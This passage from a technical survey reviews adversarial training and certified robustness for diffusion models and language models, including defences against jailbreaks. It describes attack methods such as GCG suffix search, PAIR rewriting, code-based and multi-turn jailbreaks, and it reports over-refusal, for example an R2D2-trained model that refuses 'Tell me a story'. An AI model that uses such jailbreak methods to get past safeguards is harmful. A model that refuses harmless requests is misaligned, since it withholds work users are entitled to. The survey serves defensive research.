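$$\|g(x_t,t)-n\|^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|g(x_t+b_t v,\,t)-[\,g(x_t,t)+v\,]\big\|^2$$

Here v is the added noise and λ_t is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the prediction moves by exactly v.

Each training step mixes an image with noise, sets a radius, chooses a v within that radius and updates the network on the combined loss. The radius grows with the amount of noise. With the published settings, each colour value in the noisy image can change by up to b_t² + (8/255)β, where β is a random number between 0.5 and 2. This limit is about 1 when the image is nearly pure noise and a few hundredths when it is nearly clean. A large radius in the diffusion steps where the image's content takes shape would smooth away real detail. The β term keeps the radius above zero for the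 cleanest images.

In the random version of the method, v is uniform noise within the radius. The adversarial version starts from such a v, takes one gradient step that increases the difference between g(x_t + b_t v, t) and g(x_t, t), and moves v back within the radius if necessary. The prediction is supposed to change when v is added, so a step that maximises this change may miss the v with the highest penalty. Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, but generating images takes the same time.

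In the main experiments, 90% of the training images had added Gaussian noise. The noise level is the standard deviation of that noise. For comparison, the standard deviation of CIFAR10's own colour values is 0.5. The table gives FID on CIFAR10, always measured against clean images.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.2 | – | 28.68 |
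| 90% noisy, level 0.1 | 58.05 | 79.21 | 24.70 |
| 90% noisy, level 0.2 | 102.68 | 68.04 | 24.81 |

Adversarial changes clearly helped with noisy data. The ordinary model learned to reproduce the noise, while the adversarially trained one mostly left it out, even though it had no information about which images were noisy or how noisy they were. Random changes were less reliable. They made the images worse at level 0.1, and the paper's description of their FID as far below that of ordinary training holds only at level 0.2.

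On clean data, FID rose from 7.2 to 28.68, a roughly fourfold increase that Briglia and colleagues call slight. The rise was even steeper on two other collections, from 3.49 to 19.83 on the faces in CelebA and from 9.90 to 57.13 on the bedrooms in LSUN. Briglia and colleagues suggest that FID penalises their model for removing background noise that is typical of CIFAR10. They also acknowledge that the images lose fine detail and vary less, which is a real loss for anyone with clean training data. The method did cope better with fewer generation steps on clean data. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, its FID was 37.89, compared with 224.38 for ordinary training.

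The equivariance rule can explain the smoothing. In the one-number example, the inputs 1.9 and 2.02 both lead back to 2. A network that obeyed the rule for every v would lead every input back to the same image. Part of the difference between two noisy images comes from the images underneath, and the penalty pushes the network to treat that part as noise too. Suppose the one-number images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the input rises by 0.12, as in the example, the best estimate of the noise rises by only 0.072, because part of the rise probably comes from the image. Equivariance would require the estimate to rise by 0.2, and invariance would require it to stay the same.

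Equivariance suits real images better than it suits this example, because real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Most small pixel changes do not produce another plausible image, so the network should attribute nearly all of such a change to noise. The penalty's weight determines how much real variation disappears along with the noise. Briglia and colleagues set the constant part of this weight to 0.3 and saw over-smoothing at 0.5.

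### Training against the generator's own errors

Adversarial training can also improve a diffusion model trained on clean data, with no attacker involved. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used it to correct a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the network receives real images with the right amount of noise, but during generation it receives its own output from the previous step, which already contains small errors that can build up.

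Their solution begins with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the worst distribution of inputs within a set distance of the real one. Let q be the true distribution of noisy images, q̃ a nearby distribution and p the model's. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\ \max_{\tilde q}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q(x_t|x_{t+1})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_t|x_{t+1})\big)$$

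where q̃(x_{t+1}) must lie within a distance ρ of q(x_{t+1}), and q̃(x_t) must equal q(x_t). The model thus learns to get from a slightly wrong distribution at one step to the right one at the next. Wang and colleagues prove that if this worst-case loss is at most ρ at every step, and the starting noise is also within ρ of the correct distribution, then the distribution of finished images is within ρ of the real one. The errors do not add up, because the generator's own flawed output is one of the nearby distributions that the training covers.

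Nobody can search all nearby distributions directly, so they convert the problem into noise prediction. Their theorem states that for each image and noise there is a change v to the noisy image that makes the robust problem equivalent to minimising the average of

$$\Big\|g(x_t+v,\,t)-n-\frac{v}{b_t}\Big\|^2 .$$

In the earlier example, the input changed by v = 0.12, so the target is 0.5 + 0.12/0.6 = 0.7. This matches the equivariant answer, although it comes from a different problem.

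The theorem does not identify v, but a further result shows that v is probably small, so Wang and colleagues train against the worst v up to a chosen size. They describe distributionally robust training as equivalent to adversarial training, but this last step is a proposal that the theorem does not cover. If the unknown v never exceeded the chosen size, a low worst-case loss would guarantee a low loss for that v. Their result makes it likely, but not certain, that v stays within this limit, and gradient search may miss the worst case.

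The algorithm sets v to zero and then repeats a loop three or five times. Each pass computes the loss, moves v a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss, and updates the network using the same gradient calculation. PGD instead completes all its attack steps before each network update. With the same number of updates, sharing the calculation made training 2.6 times as fast as PGD, with similar or better images.

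Wang and colleagues took models already trained on clean images and continued training them in three ways. The table shows FID with a standard sampling method for different numbers of generation steps.

| Further training | CIFAR10, 5 steps | CIFAR10, 10 steps | CIFAR10, 50 steps | ImageNet, 5 steps | ImageNet, 10 steps | ImageNet, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.91 | 21.94 | 4.34 | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 |
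| Gaussian changes | 47.57 | 20.09 | 3.42 | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 |
| Adversarial changes | 37.15 | 15.88 | 3.34 | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 |

The adversarial version had the best or nearly the best score in every column. Its largest gains came with 5 or 10 steps, where each step is longer and the errors are larger. With 200 steps on ImageNet, the three scores were 3.48, 3.08 and 3.16, so the adversarial version no longer had an advantage over random noise.

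The method in the middle row adds Gaussian noise to the input but leaves the target at n, and it still beat ordinary training in five of the six columns. Invariance can therefore be harmless, or even useful, when the changes to the input are small and random. But the method was not reliable. With another sampling method and 5 steps on ImageNet, it raised FID from 60.32 to 76.51, while adversarial training lowered it to 43.04.

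The size of the changes may also explain why adversarial training improved clean-data FID for Wang and colleagues but worsened it for Briglia and colleagues. Wang's algorithm makes up to five moves of at most 0.5 each, so it can shift a noisy image by a Euclidean distance of no more than 2.5. Briglia's radius, at a noise weight of 0.6, allows a change of about 0.4 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image, or a distance of about 22. The methods also use different targets, since Wang's loss compares the network's prediction with the true noise, while Briglia's penalty compares it with another of the network's own predictions.

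The right objective depends on what the network outputs, and not all diffusion-based models output noise. A consistency model learns to turn a noisy image into the finished one in a single step. Because it outputs the clean image, its output should stay the same when the input changes, as a classifier's should. Wang and colleagues trained a consistency model adversarially with a loss that keeps the output the same, and tested it on a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. With eight steps, FID fell from 12.62 to 10.68, and the images matched their text about as well as before.

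### Attacks on the generation process

Image quality doesn't show whether a model withstands an attacker. Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues, despite their paper's title, did not demonstrate resistance to attacks. Briglia and colleagues tested their own model by attacking it during generation. At a chosen share of the 1,000 steps, the attacker alters the half-finished image to push the next step as far off course as possible. The change is no larger than the standard deviation of the noise the process uses at that step.

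The most elaborate attack used PGD with gradients averaged over five random noise samples, so that the model's randomness could not obscure the best direction. With a quarter of the steps under attack, FID was 57.6 for the ordinary model and 25.9 for the adversarially trained one. It rose to 132.7 and 61.2 with half the steps under attack, and to 248.6 and 132.6 with all of them. Plain PGD and a single-step attack gave similar results.

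The adversarially trained model was clearly harder to disrupt, although FID is an imperfect measure of the damage. When the single-step attack altered a quarter of the steps, its FID was 19.29, better than any of the model's CIFAR10 scores without an attack. This may be because the attack restored some of the fine texture that training had smoothed away.

These attacks require access to the generator's internals, which someone who only types prompts into an image service does not have. Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a tool for analysis, not a practical threat. Their models take no prompts, so the experiments do not cover jailbreaks. An attacker does control the input when a diffusion model cleans images before they reach a classifier, but that is a separate defence. Neither paper proves a limit on how much an attack can change a generated image. Briglia and colleagues' evidence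 comes from the attacks they ran, and Wang's theorems concern the distribution of images generated without an attack.

### Memorisation and membership

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images, and Briglia and colleagues report that adversarial training makes this less common. They trained an ordinary and an adversarial model on clean CIFAR10, generated 50,000 images with each, and used an image encoder to measure how similar these were to the training images. A similarity above 0.9 roughly means that two images are the same. The adversarial model's similarities were lower overall, and fewer of its images passed 0.9, but the paper shows this only in a histogram, without counts.

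The smoothing makes this result hard to interpret. These are the same clean-data models whose FID scores were 7.2 and 28.68. An image that has lost its background and fine detail will resemble every training image less, including one the model has memorised. A blurred copy of someone's photograph could fall below 0.9 and still reveal who is in it. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model with equally poor FID, such as an earlier checkpoint.

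Song and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference against classifiers easier, which is another reason for caution. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training fits the model to a whole neighbourhood around each training record, which can widen the gap between its loss on those records and its loss on new ones. A wider gap makes it easier for an attacker who compares losses to tell whether a record was in the training set.

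The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of leakage. Briglia and colleagues looked for near-copies among the generated images. A membership attack could instead add noise to a known image and measure how well the network predicts that noise. A generator might never produce a recognisable copy and still make smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, so fewer near-copies cannot rule out greater membership leakage. Adversarial training puts no limit on either kind of leakage, whereas private training bounds the influence of each record. A test for membership leakage would compare prediction errors on training images with those on unseen images, for both the ordinary and the adversarial model.

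## What does adversarial training achieve in language models, and what has been proved?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and adversarial training against jailbreaks works on those probabilities. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a safe reply y⁺ such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply y⁻ that does what the request asks. Let x̂ be the version of the request, among all those the attacker may use, that makes the harmful reply most probable. Training solves

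$$\min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+|\hat{x})-\log p_\theta(y^-|\hat{x})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[\log p_\theta(y'|x')\big].$$

The first average makes the safe reply more probable and the harmful reply less probable under the worst prompt. The second average, taken over ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′, keeps the model useful. Without it, a model can do well by refusing every request.

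Suppose the worst prompt gives the safe reply a probability of 0.02 and the harmful one 0.10. The logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second is about −1.6. If training changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.001, the difference rises to about 6.4. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the harmful reply becomes less probable. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore put a cut-off on each term to prevent over-optimisation.

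An attack on a classifier can work by raising the loss on the right answer, and any wrong answer will do. In adversarial training of language models, the attack is designed to produce one particular harmful reply. This training also needs a kind of label, because someone has to decide which requests are harmful.

### Searching over tokens, embeddings and activations

Finding x̂ takes the most computation. An attacker can type only whole tokens, so there are no valid inputs between tokens for a gradient step to reach, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common search method, uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens and then runs the model to see which of them work. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues built GCG into R2D2, the first training method to make language models more robust to a variety of jailbreaks.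 For each attacked prompt in R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes through the model, mostly to test replacements, and 5 backward passes to calculate gradients.

Xhonneux and colleagues changed the embeddings instead. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, and their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a vector of length at most r to each one. CAT uses the gradient to adjust all the numbers in the embeddings slightly at once, so it needs only ten forward and ten backward passes to find the changes. The altered embeddings usually match no token, so no user could type them, but the rest of the network still processes them.

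The continuous methods need about 128 times less computation per attack than R2D2. A training step took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. Over a whole training run, the continuous methods needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the adversarial changes deeper in the network. They treated the model as two parts, one that turns text into activations (the numbers passed between layers) and one that turns activations into a reply. Their attack used PGD to push the activations towards a harmful reply, limiting the Euclidean distance they could move. The method takes little compute for the same reason as CAT, and it also used benign examples to keep the model useful.

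Adversarial training on changes to a prompt's embeddings, which nobody could type, also helped against typed attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests with several attacks, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded with 40% of the requests after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. They also tested a variant called CAPO, which measures the change in probabilities relative to the original model and aims for a fixed gain, so it doesn't need a set of ordinary requests to keep the model close to its original behaviour. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO stopped every attack in the main tests.

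The protection was uneven, and PAIR still had a high success rate against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. But when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma without any attacks, its robustness didn't improve, so the gains did depend on the embedding changes. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only about four data points.

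### Over-refusal

Standard tests missed a serious fault in the R2D2 model. Chat programs wrap each message in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, but common tests of knowledge, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, usually leave it out. When Xhonneux and colleagues included the template, R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?".

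The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same tendency in their own models, though these refused far fewer of 40 harmless requests written as commands. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs to be tested separately from general usefulness, with the template switched on.

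### A bound for a simplified model

R2D2 trains on suffixes like those attackers use, so it unsurprisingly helps against them. It is less obvious why training on altered embeddings also helps against suffix attacks. Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, where they prove a theorem about a much simpler model.

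In their setting, a prompt contains N worked examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query. All the answers in a prompt follow the same linear rule, y = w · x, but w differs from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer the rule from the examples without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The model is a linear transformer, a single layer of the attention mechanism used in language models with its non-linear step removed. It multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W before that layer.

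During training, an attacker shifts every example's embedding by up to r to make the answer to the query as wrong as possible. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last M inputs by up to ρ each, in imitation of a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the average error under the test attack, R, satisfies

$$R\ \le\ O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+r^4}\right)+O(1).$$

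The σ_i are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. Each singular value measures how much the matrix stretches inputs along one of its main directions. The O notation omits constants.

If the singular values stay fixed, a larger training radius lowers the bound. For two singular values of 1, the fraction with the σ terms is 2 when r = 0, 1 when r = 1 and about 0.12 when r = 2. Uneven singular values make the fraction much larger. For singular values of 2 and 0.5, it is 257 when r = 0 and about 15 when r = 1. Fu and Wang conclude that the embedding matrix's singular values should be neither too large nor too small.

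However, training also determines the embedding matrix, and the theorem does not rule out that doubling the radius could lead training to double every singular value. The numerator and denominator of the fraction would then both grow sixteenfold, and the bound would not improve.

The added constant also matters because it covers the errors of a model that ignores its prompt. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model implies that, for a fixed W, its prediction shrinks towards zero as r grows, whatever examples the prompt contains. A model that always predicts zero is immune to the attack because the prompt has no effect on it, but it is no more useful than a chatbot that refuses every request. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect robustness from embedding changes, but not to expect the model to stay useful.

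Several assumptions separate the theorem from a deployed model:

- Fu and Wang could not solve the training problem itself, so they replaced its loss with a simpler one that is never smaller, and solved that exactly.
- They assume normally distributed inputs, a special choice of starting parameters and training in infinitely small steps.
- The embedding cannot have more dimensions than the input. This one is mild. If each of 32,000 tokens counts as a list of 32,000 numbers with a single 1 in it, a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers satisfies it.
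- The test attacker may shift a fixed number of inputs by a limited distance, but may not add words or rewrite the request.
- Error means squared distance from a correct number, whereas a jailbreak succeeds when the reply is harmful.

Fu and Wang defend the comparison with two arguments from similarity: a real language model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication, and earlier experiments found that linear attention shares properties with ordinary attention. Even for the simplified model, the theorem bounds an average up to unknown constants, so it can't certify any particular prompt.

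### Tests on six models

Fu and Wang used the bound to design ER-CAT, a new version of CAT that adds a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. The penalty makes training raise the small singular values and lower the large ones. They tested ER-CAT on six open models with six attacks, four that add a suffix and two that rewrite the whole request. Each attack used 100 harmful requests with five tries per prompt, and a judge model decided which tries succeeded.

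The table's attack columns give the average success rate over the six attacks, in percent. Usefulness is the percentage of comparisons, corrected for length, in which another judge model preferred the tested model's replies to those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
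| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Both methods made every model much harder to attack on average, but they also reduced every model's usefulness, often severely. Mistral-7B went from beating Davinci-003 in 91% of comparisons to losing most of them.

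The evidence that ER-CAT improves on CAT is mixed. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT kept more usefulness than CAT, but somewhat more attacks succeeded. On Llama-2 and Qwen, it kept less usefulness, but fewer attacks succeeded. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, it was worse on average for both usefulness and attack success. Fu and Wang describe the overall result as a better tradeoff, which fits the first four models but not the last two.

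It's also unclear how much the singular values contributed. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a smaller weight alone could preserve more usefulness. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1 had surprisingly little effect, which they attributed to the optimiser. They did not report a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would have separated the two explanations.

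### Harder and more varied training attacks

CAT gives every training example equal weight, so a few requests that the model handles badly can disappear in the average. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) present in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. It applies the idea of distributionally robust optimisation, which also appeared in the diffusion work of Wang and colleagues, to the weights of the training examples. Leaving out a term that limits the reweighting, it replaces the average of the losses L₁ to L_n with

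$$c\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/c}\Big).$$

A small c concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, while a large c weights all examples almost equally. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the third gets 91% of the weight when c = 1 and 40% when c = 10. One version of WARDEN learns c along with the model, and another computes the best value at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests, asked directly and with three kinds of jailbreak. The table gives some of their results in percent, with attack success averaged over these four ways of asking. The last column shows performance on the 40 harmless requests from Xhonneux and colleagues.

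| Model | Training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.6 | 59.1 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 | 57.1 | 90 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT with WARDEN, learned c | 3.9 | 56.7 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 58.2 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, computed c | 12.1 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 51.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, computed c | 20.6 | 52.4 | 95 |
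| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.0 | 64.9 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 64.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, learned c | 0.0 | 63.6 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, computed c | 4.5 | 64.0 | 100 |

WARDEN usually reduced the number of successful attacks, with the largest reductions where the original method had left many. Some of these gains came with heavy over-refusal. On Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN nearly halved attack success, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The MMLU score changed by less than two points, so MMLU alone would not have revealed this loss of usefulness. On Llama-3, the version with no successful attacks scored only 65% on harmless requests.

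Zhang and colleagues concede that emphasising hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks substantially different from those in training. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to widen the range of training attacks. They argue that earlier latent methods push the model towards one fixed harmful reply, or towards plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code and other languages.

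Their attack, which has no target reply, adds 64 directions, one at a time, to the activations at layer 10 and records how each one shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over several harmful requests. It adjusts the directions to maximise the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are these 64 shifts. The sum is large when the shifts are long and point different ways. For two shifts of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions, while keeping its replies to benign requests close to the original model's. No one has to write harmful replies, but people still have to sort the requests into harmful and benign.

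Chen and colleagues compared this with Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted method. The harm score below is an average across seven jailbreaks. It comes from StrongREJECT, which automatically rates how far a reply complies with a harmful request. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused. The last column gives win rates, with the original model's set at 50.

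| Model | Training | Harm score | Over-refusal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted | 6.6 | 38.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 1.2 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted | 12.7 | 4.7 | 47.0 |
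| Mistral-7B | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2 | 48.5 |

The target-free method had a lower harm score and less over-refusal than the targeted method on all three models. Its clearest advantage was against CodeChameleon, a code-based attack against which the targeted method had achieved little. On Qwen, the harm score fell from 23.3 in the original model to 19.9 with targeted training and 6.3 with target-free training. Target-free training still roughly doubled over-refusal on Qwen and Llama-3 relative to the original models. Over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of prompt, because the training data included 1,000 prompts from the same benchmark as the over-refusal test, though not the test prompts themselves.

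Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the directions. In a separate experiment with 512 directions, training on the 64 least similar ones worked as well as training on all of them, and both beat training on a single targeted direction. Comparing those 64 with 64 similar directions would have tested the claim better, because it would have varied the similarity while keeping the number fixed.

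### Prompts outside the radius

A limit on embedding changes excludes most of what a jailbreaker would do. Adding "Could you please" to a request adds several tokens, which no change to the existing embeddings can do. Even replacing one token usually exceeds the limit. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues limited changes to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. A paraphrase can keep the whole meaning of a request and still be far outside that limit.

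Multi-turn conversations fit even less well. The attacker writes each message after seeing the last reply, and can split a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own. The training set may contain no harmful request that resembles any of these questions. Changes to activations deeper in the network may capture more of a prompt's meaning, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 64 directions cover only the area near the original activations, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated patterns.

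When CAT protects a model against PAIR, that is because the training generalised to prompts outside the radius. Even a perfect defence within the radius would not guarantee this.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why no other radius is obviously better. There is no natural limit on how far an attacker may change a prompt, because a chatbot should not give out instructions for a bomb under any prompt. Photographs do have such a limit, since a photograph has to stay nearly the same for its label to remain right.

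Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks easier to prevent, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be conveyed in many forms, including a series of individually harmless answers, so it's hard to define what the model must avoid, let alone check that it always avoids it.

### Why the results are hard to evaluate

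To test an image classifier, a researcher can run PGD and count the wrong labels. Rando and colleagues argue that both steps are unreliable for language models. Automated searches for the worst prompt are weak, and people still find better jailbreaks by hand. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a strong defence or a poor search. Attackers have since defeated many published defences by adapting to each one.

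Small samples add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0% for Llama-3 comes from 40 requests. If an attack worked on 7% of all such requests, a random sample of 40 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues also used 40 requests. None of the models in these four sets of experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about much larger systems.

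Counting successful attacks is no easier, because even people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. According to Rando and colleagues, many judge models count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and attackers can also fool the judges. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful replies.

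No single test measures usefulness either, as the gap between results on MMLU and on harmless requests shows. Companies also change their commercial models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same version.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness, rather than expose a flaw in a working product, study narrower problems with precise rules. For example, researchers could allow the attacker only a fixed-length prefix or a limited number of changes to a sentence. A defence that met this standard might still fail against an attacker without those limits, and they admit the same of defences against small pixel changes in image research. But they see little hope of solving the general problem if researchers can't make progress on the restricted ones.

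## Can a robustness certificate be issued for generated text or images?

Randomized smoothing provides proofs against attackers who can make only limited changes, which is the kind of restricted problem that Rando and colleagues recommend. It runs a classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no change to the input smaller than

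$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter that answer. Here r is a Euclidean distance, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar inputs are hard to tell apart. In the worst case, a change of size s lowers the majority answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which reaches one half when s = r. In the example, a change of 0.3 still leaves the answer with at least 75% of the votes. Nobody can compute p exactly, so a program counts votes to calculate a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The proof requires no access to the model's internals.

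If the method were applied directly to a chatbot, it would treat each different sentence as a separate class. Suppose a user sends a harmful question with a picture, and the chatbot refuses on 95 of 100 noisy copies of the picture. If the wording of the refusals varies, the most common sentence might appear only eight times. No sentence has a majority, so the method certifies nothing, even though the chatbot consistently refused.

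### Sorting replies into classes

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with an oracle classifier, a second model that sorts the replies into a few classes. In content moderation, the classes are harmful and harmless. For a robot, they are the possible actions, such as opening the gripper. For general questions, the oracle compares each new reply with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any earlier reply that means the same. If there is no match, the new reply starts a new class. The system then returns the reply with the most votes.

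In the moderation version, the system returns only a verdict on the model's replies, and the certificate covers only that verdict. If a service instead sent users the model's reply to a single noisy image, an attack just inside the certified radius could make almost half of those replies harmful even though the certificate still held.

The oracle also makes mistakes. Let q be the probability that it puts a reply in the majority class, p the probability that the reply really belongs there, and η the oracle's error rate. Seferis and colleagues assume two classes and an oracle that errs equally often in both directions, so that

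$$q=p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.90 on q and η = 0.05, the lower bound on p is 0.944. The radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80 because most replies belong to the majority class, so equal error rates remove more votes from that class than they add to it.

The correction therefore gives a larger certified radius when the oracle is worse. Seferis and colleagues describe η as an upper limit on the error rate, but the formula is safe only if η is no higher than the true rate. If a developer sets η to 0.05 when the true rate is 0.01, the formula gives a radius of 0.80, but the correct radius is about 0.66.

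They also prove that the uncorrected radius is safe for any error rate below one half, but the proof relies on the same symmetry. Suppose the oracle never mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, but calls 5% of harmful replies harmless. If harmless is the majority class, every error adds to its count. The true bound is then (0.90 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.895, and the radius is 0.63, slightly below the uncorrected 0.64. If the oracle missed 30% of harmful replies, the radius would be 0.53. One-sided errors are plausible, since a judge model may classify ordinary replies correctly but miss harmful ones in unusual forms.

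A more cautious developer could treat the generator and the oracle as a single classifier. The radius of 0.64 then holds without any assumption about errors, but it guarantees only that the oracle's majority verdict stays the same. The guarantee doesn't cover replies that the oracle misjudges.

### Sample counts and the size of the radius

Certification usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies per input, which is slow for a model that generates text one token at a time. Using fewer copies gives a smaller radius. With 100 unanimous votes, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. The radius rises to 1.23 with 1,000 unanimous votes and 1.60 with 10,000.

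Seferis and colleagues found similar ratios when they tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful prompts with pictures, using Gemma 2 as the oracle. On average, the radius from 100 samples was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 and half the radius from 10,000. On four A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. An ordinary reply took about 1.6 seconds. They could not certify some prompts because LLaVA's replies to the noisy images were mostly harmful.

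The certified changes are small compared with those made by known attacks. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.6 allows a change of about 1/255 to every value. The jailbreak images that Schlarmann and colleagues used against LLaVA changed values by up to 16/255. An attack that changed every value by 16/255 would move the image by about 24, far outside any radius that 10,000 samples can certify at this noise level.

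The certificate also covers only changes to the image. The text prompt stays fixed during certification, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker rewrites the prompt. Seferis and colleagues note that a developer could add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings, but they leave changes to the words themselves as an open problem.

### Limiting how far an output moves

For an image or an embedding, a proof that the output moves only a limited distance can be more useful than a proof that it stays in the same class. *Center Smoothing* (2021) provides this distance guarantee for any model whose outputs have a measure of distance. It runs the model on noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the ball's centre as the smoothed output.

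Let R be large enough that, for every allowed change to the input, the ball of radius R around this centre contains more than half of the outputs. After an attack, the smallest ball containing at least half of the new outputs therefore has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap, because one contains more than half of the new outputs and the other contains at least half, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

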